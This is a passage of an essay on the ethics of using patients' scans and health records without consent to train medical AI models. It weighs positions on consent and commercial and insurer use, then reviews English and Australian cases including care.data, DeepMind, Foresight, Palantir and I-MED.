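Ploug also argues that research can cause harms other than privacy breaches. It can add to the stigma of a whole group, even if nobody identifies any of its members. Ploug cites a study, based partly on health records, which found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the Danish health system about €1,400 a year more than average. Findings like this could encourage the public to resent obese patients. A mortality model could have a similar effect if its developers reported that people from a certain neighbourhood or ethnic group had "high-risk" chests.

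This harm is real, but individual consent does little to prevent it. If 90% of obese patients agree to a study, its findings will affect the other 10% just as much. Ploug suggests that people who foresee the harm can refuse and persuade others to do the same, but a few refusals won't stop a study of half a million scans. An outside committee that can reject or change the research question would protect the group better.

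Ploug argues that the distorted results caused by consent bias can't create a duty to take part. At most, they are a reason to enforce a duty that people already have. Ploug also says that nobody has shown the bias to be widespread, that it may be too small to cause real harm, and that statisticians can correct for some of it. The first argument is right, but these practical objections are weaker for outcome-trained models, because the scans most needed for training come from patients who die before anyone can ask for their consent.

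The best argument for consent is that people have a claim to decide who uses their bodies and for what, whether or not the use harms them. A surgeon wrongs an unconscious patient by secretly photographing them for a private collection, much as someone wrongs a stranger by secretly reading their diary. If this claim extends to images of the inside of the body and to the history of an illness, a hospital that uses a scan without asking violates it, however good its security.

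Many people seem to care about control for its own sake. In one survey covered by *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing*, 92% of respondents wanted to be asked before anyone used their data, and 40% of those people had no concerns about privacy.

Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that losing control of a record doesn't change the course of a person's life, so it is a much smaller violation than doing something to the person's body. Faden and colleagues similarly think that autonomy mainly protects choices that shape a life, and that many decisions in a hospital do not. I expect most patients would consider training a heart-disease model one of the less important decisions. But some would not, and a hospital can't identify them without giving patients a chance to object.

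### One scan, three users

The arguments support different conclusions about the same X-ray depending on who uses it. A public hospital might train a model on it and use the model on its own patients. A company might train the model and sell it back to the hospital, or an insurer might use the model to price life insurance. The table shows which of these uses would be acceptable without consent under each position.

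| Position | Public hospital | Company that sells the model back | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rescue (Porsdam Mann and colleagues) | Yes, if the risk is minimal | Yes, if the benefit to patients is still large | No, because some people pay a high price |
| Fairness (Ballantyne and Schaefer) | Yes, with full transparency | No, because nobody may commercialise the results | No |
| Nobody owns the data (Larson and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the hospital neither sells the scans nor gives the company exclusive access | No, unless pricing insurance counts as helping future patients |
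| Consent (Ploug) | No | No | No |

The man's privacy may be equally safe with the hospital and the company. The objection to the company is that taxpayers pay for the scan and then pay again for the model. A cheap licence for the hospitals that supplied the scans would address this better than paying patients, who would get £10 each if £5 million were divided among 500,000 of them.

Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on commercial use would prevent the double payment, but a public body would then have to pay for testing, regulatory approval and years of maintenance. The Stanford rule is more practical. Borfitz (2020), in *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*, reports that Larson would let hospitals charge a reasonable fee for access but not make exclusive deals. The rule also lets a company fund research at a hospital that gives it scans, provided the money is for the research and not for the data,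 but in practice the two would be hard to tell apart. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* recommends a more open arrangement for Britain, with standard prices for data and any profits reinvested in health technology.

None of the arguments for skipping consent supports an insurer's use of the model to set prices, even though the insurer could say that it already asks about age and smoking and that accurate prices are fairer to healthy customers. Patients are supposed to give up their scans because doing so burdens them little and helps the sick. If an insurer used the model, the people at highest risk would pay more and nobody would get better care.

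Requiring consent from the people in the training data would not stop an insurer from using the finished model on people who had refused. In 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared de-identified data with companies building tools to help insurers predict customers' risk of disease, despite an earlier assurance that insurers would not get access. UK Biobank replied that this was health research of the kind its volunteers had agreed to. The volunteers had all given consent, but this did not keep their data away from the insurance industry. A law against using predictions of disease to set premiums would protect people more reliably than consent would.

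Governments can also find new uses for health data. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that American immigration officers would get access to personal data, including home addresses, on the 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The officers wanted to find people in the country illegally. A federal judge blocked the sharing of data from states that had sued, but ruled in December 2025 that officials could share basic details such as addresses. The data came from enrolment records rather than scans, and no researcher was involved, but people had given their addresses to get medical care, and many could not have foreseen this use.

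Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, warns that a worse government may later control a database built under a democratic one. A patient who consents today can't predict that any better than an ethics board can. The danger is therefore a reason to delete names and addresses from research files and to destroy linked files when a project ends, whether or not the patients consented to the research.

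### A patient who would have refused and has died

Suppose a woman who died in 2015 had told her daughter that no company should ever use her medical records. Nobody wrote down her objection, and her X-ray is still in the hospital's archive.

Using the dead woman's X-ray doesn't burden her in the ordinary sense, but she has no duty of easy rescue, because dead people have no duties. At most, it was wrong of her to object while she was alive.

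Many people think that a person's wishes still count after death. Courts enforce wills, and doctors generally don't take organs from someone who refused to donate them, even though a kidney could save a life. Leaving one X-ray out of a set of 500,000 would almost never lead to a death, so it is hard to see why a hospital should respect a refusal to donate organs but ignore a refusal to share scans. Removing an organ interferes with the body, while copying an X-ray does not, but a single X-ray is also far less likely to save anyone, which is a strong reason to respect the refusal to share it.

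A hospital should therefore respect any refusal it has on record. The woman's case is harder because hers was never recorded. If 4% of 50,000 dead patients would have refused, nobody can tell which 2,000 they are. Leaving out all 50,000 would respect the wishes of those 2,000 but remove every death from the training data. A reasonable compromise is to use the scans, let relatives report an objection, and avoid uses that many of the dead would probably have opposed, such as pricing insurance. *Ethical aspects of sudden cardiac arrest research using observational data* deals with a similar group, most of whom die before anyone can ask them, and concludes that patients should still have some form of control over their data.

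### Whether researchers must warn the living

A model might give some living patients in its own training data a high risk of dying soon. Many of them need no warning because they have already outlived the prediction, as when the model predicts death within ten years of an X-ray taken more than ten years ago. The question of whether to warn patients arises with more recent scans, which survival training can use after only a year or two of follow-up.

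Anyone who relies on the duty of easy rescue to justify taking the scans has to accept that it applies to researchers too. If they could save a patient's life with a phone call, they ought to make it. How much they owe the patient depends on what the model has found:

- **A visible disease.** If the model marks a probable lung tumour and a radiologist confirms it, someone must tell the patient's doctor promptly.
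- **A high risk of a preventable disease.** If the model predicts heart attacks and has proved accurate in similar patients, the hospital should tell the doctor, who can check the patient's cholesterol and consider a statin.
- **A high risk of death from any cause.** The case for a warning is much weaker. In the main CXR-risk test group, almost half of the people in the top band had no recorded death during follow-up. A warning would have frightened them all without telling any of them what to do.

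The last judgement could change if a trial showed that warnings based on scans saved lives, as the Taiwanese trial did for ECGs. Researchers would then have little excuse for withholding such warnings.

Using scans without consent makes it harder to warn patients about illnesses that researchers find. A consent form can ask patients whether they want to hear about unexpected findings. Without one, a patient might learn from the same letter that their scan was used in research and that they may have a fatal illness. It would be kinder for the news to come from the patient's own doctor.

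Researchers have no duty to warn patients if doing so is impossible, but de-identifying the scans usually doesn't make it impossible. Whoever sets up the project decides in advance whether to keep the key that links codes to names. Even without the key, the hospital usually still has the original scans with names attached, and can run the finished model on them to find the same patients without re-identifying the research data. A warning is impossible only if the hospital has lost the originals or can no longer trace the patient.

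### Choices between consent and no consent

A hospital has options between asking every patient about every study and asking nobody. The main options differ in how much say they give patients and how much data they lose.

| Option | What a patient can do | Effect on the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each study | Agree or refuse each time | Large losses | Patients tire of requests, and the dead can't answer |
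| Broad consent | Agree once to a general kind of research | Smaller losses if staff ask in person | Nobody can foresee all the later uses |
| Meta consent | Decide which kinds of research need a new request | Depends on what people choose | Complicated, and no help with old scans |
| Opt-out | Object | Usually small losses | Fails people who never hear of it |
| Notice without choice | Find out and complain | No direct losses | Nobody can refuse |
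| Patient panel | Rely on other patients to decide | No direct losses | Unusual objections may go unheard |

Ploug favours meta consent, under which a patient might give general permission for research by public hospitals but ask to be contacted whenever a company wants the data. This would suit people scanned from now on, and it lets them distinguish between the three users better than a single yes or no does.

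Broad consent is simpler, but it is hard to say what people have agreed to. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* points out that machine learning is valuable partly because it finds things nobody predicted, which makes the research difficult to describe in advance. *Patients to learn from* suggests that patients should consent to how a programme is governed, including who makes the decisions and under what rules, instead of to a list of projects. That is more honest than pretending to know the projects, but it works only if the rules don't change later without the patients' knowledge.

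Megan Doerr, a genetic counsellor at the research organisation Sage Bionetworks, told Borfitz that hospitals should have to notify people but not let them opt out, because refusals would make the data more biased. She wants society to consent collectively by passing laws. For most models, an opt-out reduces precision too little to justify removing it. If 4% of patients object and they are otherwise typical, a training set with 1,000 deaths loses 40 of them, and the standard error of a hazard ratio rises by about 2%. Doerr's worry is more serious for small groups. If a group has only 100 deaths in the data and 30% of its members object, the standard error for that group rises by about 20%. But a group with that many objectors probably has a reason to distrust the hospital, and overriding their refusals would give them another reason to distrust it.

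Members of a patient panel can study a project for hours, question the researchers and reject a bad use on everyone's behalf. Ordinary people may prefer this to individual choice after studying the issue. *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* describes two Australian citizens' juries. One decided that asking very large numbers of people for consent was impractical and would bias the data, and it favoured leaving decisions to an independent body.

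However, a panel can easily miss a minority's objection. If 5% of patients object strongly to a project, there is a 54% chance that a panel of 12 randomly chosen patients will include none of them. An opt-out protects those people if they are alive and know about it. The panel can protect patients who have died better than an opt-out can, by turning down projects that many of them would probably have refused.

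## How patients have responded when their records were used without asking

A project can satisfy the law, an ethics board and a panel of patients, and still fail when the wider public hears about it. Since 2013, England has tried three times to use most of the population's GP records for research without asking each patient, and all three attempts were paused or closed. Although most of the cases involve written records rather than scans, they show what people object to when they find out.

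### What a social licence is

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, use "social licence" to mean the public's informal acceptance of an activity, which can depend on stricter conditions than the law sets. An organisation that follows every regulation but lacks this acceptance can expect continuing opposition. Carter and colleagues argue that people cooperate with research when they think it serves the public good, doesn't exploit them and gives something back.

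A project can have individual patients' consent without a social licence, meaning acceptance by the public as a whole, or a social licence without consent. UK Biobank had its volunteers' consent but was still criticised over its dealings with companies that serve insurers. England's cancer registry has collected patients' details without consent for decades, with little protest. Edinburgh Law School (2021) adds that a project can lose its social licence, so its leaders have to keep showing that they deserve trust.

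A social licence doesn't prove that a project is right. Most people might accept a use that wrongs a minority, or accept it only because someone misled them.

### Two attempts to collect GP records

NHS England announced care.data in 2013. *Opting out of care.data* describes its aim as collecting patients' records, removing identifiers and linking the records in one central database. A 2012 Act let officials demand the records from GPs without patients' consent, though patients could opt out through their GP.

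In January 2014 NHS England sent households across England a leaflet about care.data, its new collection of patient data. The leaflet did not give the programme's name or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll the next month fewer than a third of adults recalled receiving it. Then the *Daily Telegraph* reported that an actuaries' society had obtained hospital data on 47 million patients and used them to help insurers set prices. Those data came from an older collection, but the story made assurances about care.data hard to believe. NHS England postponed the programme that month and closed it in July 2016, by which time more than a million people had opted out of sharing their confidential data.

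Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues (2015) titled their paper *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection*, after the suspicion that officials were counting on people not to notice. *Care.data and access to UK health records* criticises the care.data programme's weak protection of anonymity, unsuitable opt-out and unclear rules on who could get the data. Carter and colleagues also note that patients had told their GPs things in confidence, and that care.data would have turned those GPs into suppliers of data to others.

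The government tried again in May 2021 with a scheme called GP Data for Planning and Research. It gave patients about six weeks to opt out, during a pandemic and with little publicity. Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners objected, and the government postponed the collection, then suspended it indefinitely.

Many patients also opted out nationally, which removed their confidential information from other research. In a letter of August 2026, a health minister said the scheme had pushed the national opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*).

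Losing the whole collection was a much bigger setback than losing 5% of patients, which would do little damage to most models. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that in 2024, eleven years after the announcement of care.data, a government-commissioned review still called a central system for research on GP data England's "highest data priority".

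### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys are suddenly failing. It was using the records to test the app, and most of the patients had no kidney failure, but the trust treated the transfer as part of their care, for which doctors can usually assume consent.

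The Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken that law. The trust had not properly told patients, who would not have expected their records to be used in this way. The Commissioner also doubted that a safety test needed so many records. She did not fine the trust, which promised to change its practices and continued to use the app.

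The contract prohibited DeepMind from sharing the records with Google or using machine learning on them, according to techyes' *Google deepmind royal free 2015 data deal ico ruling illegal*, so the company was not secretly training a model. DeepMind admitted that it should have explained the project better and had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS".

DeepMind had also said publicly that it would never connect patients' data to Google's products or services. In 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. Google said the hospitals would still control the data, but critics considered the promise broken. Patients who trust a small company with their scans cannot control who later buys or absorbs it.

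### Foresight

Foresight is the closest English parallel to the proposal because its developers trained it on what later happened to patients, though they used coded medical records instead of scans. It learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a heart attack or a hospital admission, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a sentence.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London had already built a version of Foresight with records from two NHS trusts. They trained the national version on de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The team hoped to add scans, blood tests and doctors' notes later.

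The security was good by the standards discussed earlier. The records and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the companies that supplied the computing power could not see either. The problem was with the GP records, which NHS England had collected in 2020 for Covid-19 purposes only.

The May 2025 announcement of Foresight described a model that could predict heart attacks and new diagnoses and help the health service prevent disease. It mentioned only towards the end that the work was "currently restricted to Covid-related research" (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*). A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it about this use of GP data. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, wanted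 to be sure the data weren't "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England agreed to the pause while its data protection officer reviewed the case. NHS England defended the project, saying a group of GP representatives had reviewed the agreement under which researchers used the data.

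The privacy campaign group medConfidential disputed this defence in a complaint to the Commissioner, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It found that the GP group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but Foresight began only in 2023 and does not appear in any of the GP group's published minutes. Both accounts can be true, because the agreement covered a large programme of research on Covid-19 and heart disease, and a board at Health Data Research UK, the institute that ran the programme, approved individual projects within it.

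After the pause, NHS England sent the institute's other pending projects to its own independent advisers. The board had already approved these projects, but according to medConfidential, the advisers at first declined to support most of them. This suggests the board was less strict than the advisers, which supports the GPs' complaint about the approval process.

According to the complaint, national opt-outs did not apply to this data because of a pandemic exception. Someone who had formally refused research on their records could therefore have been among the 57 million.

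Foresight's developers described their work in a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is very hostile to the project, quotes the preprint's statement that the team had trained several versions of the model and started to measure their accuracy. But the team had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment before the pause, so the preprint contains none, as medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out. After two years of work on the records of almost everyone in England, there is no public figure for the model's accuracy.

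NHS England paused Foresight because doctors objected, and the project was still paused in September 2026, more than a year later. By medConfidential's account, the Information Commissioner found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project. If so, the regulator did not stop the project. The long pause is what Carter and colleagues would expect of a project that complies with the law but has no social licence.

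New government directions from February 2026 let NHS England share the same GP records for research beyond Covid-19, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. They apply only to people who have explicitly agreed to take part in a study, such as UK Biobank's volunteers, so they wouldn't cover a model trained on the whole population. But Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* reports that GPs' representatives worried researchers would not always have patients' consent in practice.

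### Palantir and the recent opt-outs

Palantir is an American software company best known for its work for military, intelligence and immigration agencies. Since 2023 it has led the group of suppliers that runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital data for tasks such as scheduling appointments. The government has to decide by the end of December 2026 whether to extend the contract (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*).

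The platform is mainly for running the health service, not training models. Its critics object partly to Palantir and partly to what officials have told the public. In July 2026 NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request* says that three Palantir engineers had administrative access to one national part of the system, to provide technical support. Patients might well have accepted such limited access if NHS England had told them about it at the start.

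Ministers also promised MPs in 2023 that the platform would not include GP data. Campbell (2026), in *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, describes a note that Palantir sent to a health minister in February 2026 arguing for joining GP and hospital data. Campbell works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the contract, but Palantir acknowledges in the note that the previous government had ruled GP data out.

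In the August 2026 letter, the minister reported about 60,000 new national opt-outs in four months, after a rise of about 20,000 when the government announced the platform in 2023. The minister attributed the recent rise to media interest, and said separately that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share their data. The evidence that Palantir caused the opt-outs is therefore mostly their timing.

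Sixty thousand people are about 0.1% of England's population, and a loss that small would make no measurable difference to most models. By the minister's figures, the 2021 scheme led to a rise in opt-outs about 40 times as large.

Opting out may also fail to keep a patient's records off Palantir's platform. The national opt-out doesn't apply to a patient's own care, so hospitals can still use the platform to schedule that patient's operation. But the opt-out can remove the patient's records from a university cancer study that has nothing to do with Palantir.

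The House of Commons health committee has advised the government to leave the contract for Palantir's data platform in February 2027. In a letter quoted in Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, the committee warned that "serious mistrust" of the company could deter patients from sharing data.

### Scans from an Australian radiology chain

The case most like the proposal comes from Australia, where I-MED runs 250 radiology clinics. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the Sydney company Harrison.ai, fewer than 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of radiologists' reports. (A study is all the images from one session.) Annalise.ai used the data to develop software that helps radiologists read scans.

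The figures come from the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), whose *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* confirms that I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. The news site Crikey made the transfer public in September 2024. Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI* put the number of scans at hundreds of thousands at the time, but the regulator later gave only an upper limit. The Attorney-General and the Greens were among those who raised concerns, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*.

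I-MED argued that it didn't need consent because it had de-identified the data. It had replaced names and patient numbers with codes, shifted dates at random, grouped unusual values together, and blacked out text in the images and around their edges. Its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from identifying anyone or passing the data on. Annalise.ai reported a very small number of cases in which personal information had remained in the data, and the companies deleted or de-identified that information.

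In July 2025 the regulator accepted I-MED's argument and closed its inquiries. Under Australian law, data stop being personal information if identifying someone would be so impractical that it is very unlikely to happen. The regulator's staff checked samples and found nothing that identified a patient. But the OAIC's *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise* says that the regulator never opened a formal investigation or forced the companies to produce documents, and that the outcome should not be read as an endorsement.

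Software can match two X-rays of the same chest even with the text blacked out, but the regulator's conclusion is reasonable as long as the data stay in one secure place.

I-MED's method would also need changes before anyone could train a model on patients' deaths. Shifting each date separately would make the time between scan and death wrong, so I-MED would have to shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount or calculate the survival time first. The Australian model was designed to recognise what a scan shows, so its developers did not need to know what later happened to the patients.

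The row did the research very little harm, since Annalise.ai had received the data more than two years before the news broke. Patients had no chance to object in time. A company that expects opposition could wrongly conclude from this that keeping quiet works.

### What people say when researchers ask them

People's answers depend on what a survey asks. In one survey mentioned earlier, 92% wanted to be asked before anyone used their data. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey of about 2,000 British adults for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, just over half supported companies using health data for research and about a quarter opposed it. About six in ten said they would rather let companies have the data than lose the benefits of the research.

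These results are compatible, because someone can want to be asked, intend to say yes, and still prefer research without consent to no research. *Giving something back* (Stockdale, Cassell and Ford, 2018) reviewed studies of public opinion in Britain and Ireland. Its title comes from one reason people give for supporting research on their records.

The type of company also matters. In workshops for the Wellcome project, many people accepted drug companies developing treatments but rejected insurers and marketing firms. This fits the reaction to care.data, where the news about insurers did serious damage. Survey questions about "companies" in general are therefore a poor guide to how patients would react to a particular buyer of a model trained on their scans.

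None of these surveys asked about training AI on de-identified scans. People might object less to the use of their X-rays than to the use of what they told their GP. They might also be more uneasy about a model that predicts their death than about one that detects broken wrists.

Opt-out rates are an even weaker measure of acceptance. In the Australian experiment with mothers, about three quarters would probably have done nothing whether the rule was opt-in or opt-out. The roughly 95% of people in England who have not opted out include supporters, people who don't care, and people who have never heard of the opt-out.

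Citizens' juries partly solve this problem, because their members hear evidence for several days before they decide. In 2021, English juries compared three ways the health service had shared patient data during the pandemic. They gave their strongest support to OpenSAFELY. It doesn't ask patients for consent either, but it lets researchers run code on GP records without seeing the records, and it publishes a log of every analysis.

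### What the objections were about

Nobody asked the patients for consent in any of the six cases, so the lack of consent alone can't explain why some projects collapsed and others survived. The table compares other features that might explain the difference.

| Case | Did people know beforehand? | Did the purpose change? | Which companies drew objections? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data | Most did not recall the leaflet | No | Insurers | Closed in 2016 |
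| Royal Free | No | Yes, from care to testing an app | DeepMind and Google | Breach of the law, but the app continued |
| 2021 GP plan | Six weeks' notice, little publicity | No | None in particular | Suspended before it began |
| Foresight | No, and neither did GPs' leaders | Yes, in the GPs' view | None in particular | Paused since June 2025 |
| Palantir | Partly | Not yet, but critics fear it | Palantir | Contract under review |
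| I-MED | No | Yes, from care to building a product | Harrison.ai | Inquiries closed without action |

Poor disclosure is the only feature in the table that all six cases share. Objections to a changed purpose were strongest where someone had made a specific promise, as with the Covid-19 data. Involving a disliked company increased opposition, but Foresight and the 2021 plan also met opposition without one.

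OpenSAFELY and Foresight both used GP records on a national scale without consent and kept them in a secure system. The BMA and the RCGP objected to Foresight but supported OpenSAFELY's expansion beyond Covid-19 in the same year. The main difference was that NHS England had sought their agreement to the expansion before it began.

This evidence may not reflect patients' views, because the loudest objectors were doctors' organisations, campaigners, journalists and MPs. GPs have their own reasons to object, since they are legally responsible for their patients' records. The evidence also comes only from cases that became public rows. Many other projects use records without consent and attract no attention, and it is impossible to tell how many of them patients would accept if they knew.

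The pattern is also consistent with patients caring about consent. People who opted out in 2021 were refusing permission in the only way they could, and some would have refused no matter how well the government had explained the plan. Secrecy and missing consent are hard to separate, because a hospital that asks each patient can't keep the project secret. Patients who complain about secrecy may be objecting to never having had the chance to say no.

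The cases suggest that a hospital with an archive of old X-rays should announce a project before it starts, name every company involved, honour existing opt-outs, and treat any later change of purpose as a new project with its own announcement. The hospital would probably lose a few per cent of its living patients to opt-outs, far less than NHS England lost when it shut down care.data. Patients who have died can't be told, but their relatives and doctors would hear the announcement, and relatives and doctors were the ones who objected at Alder Hey and in the Foresight case.
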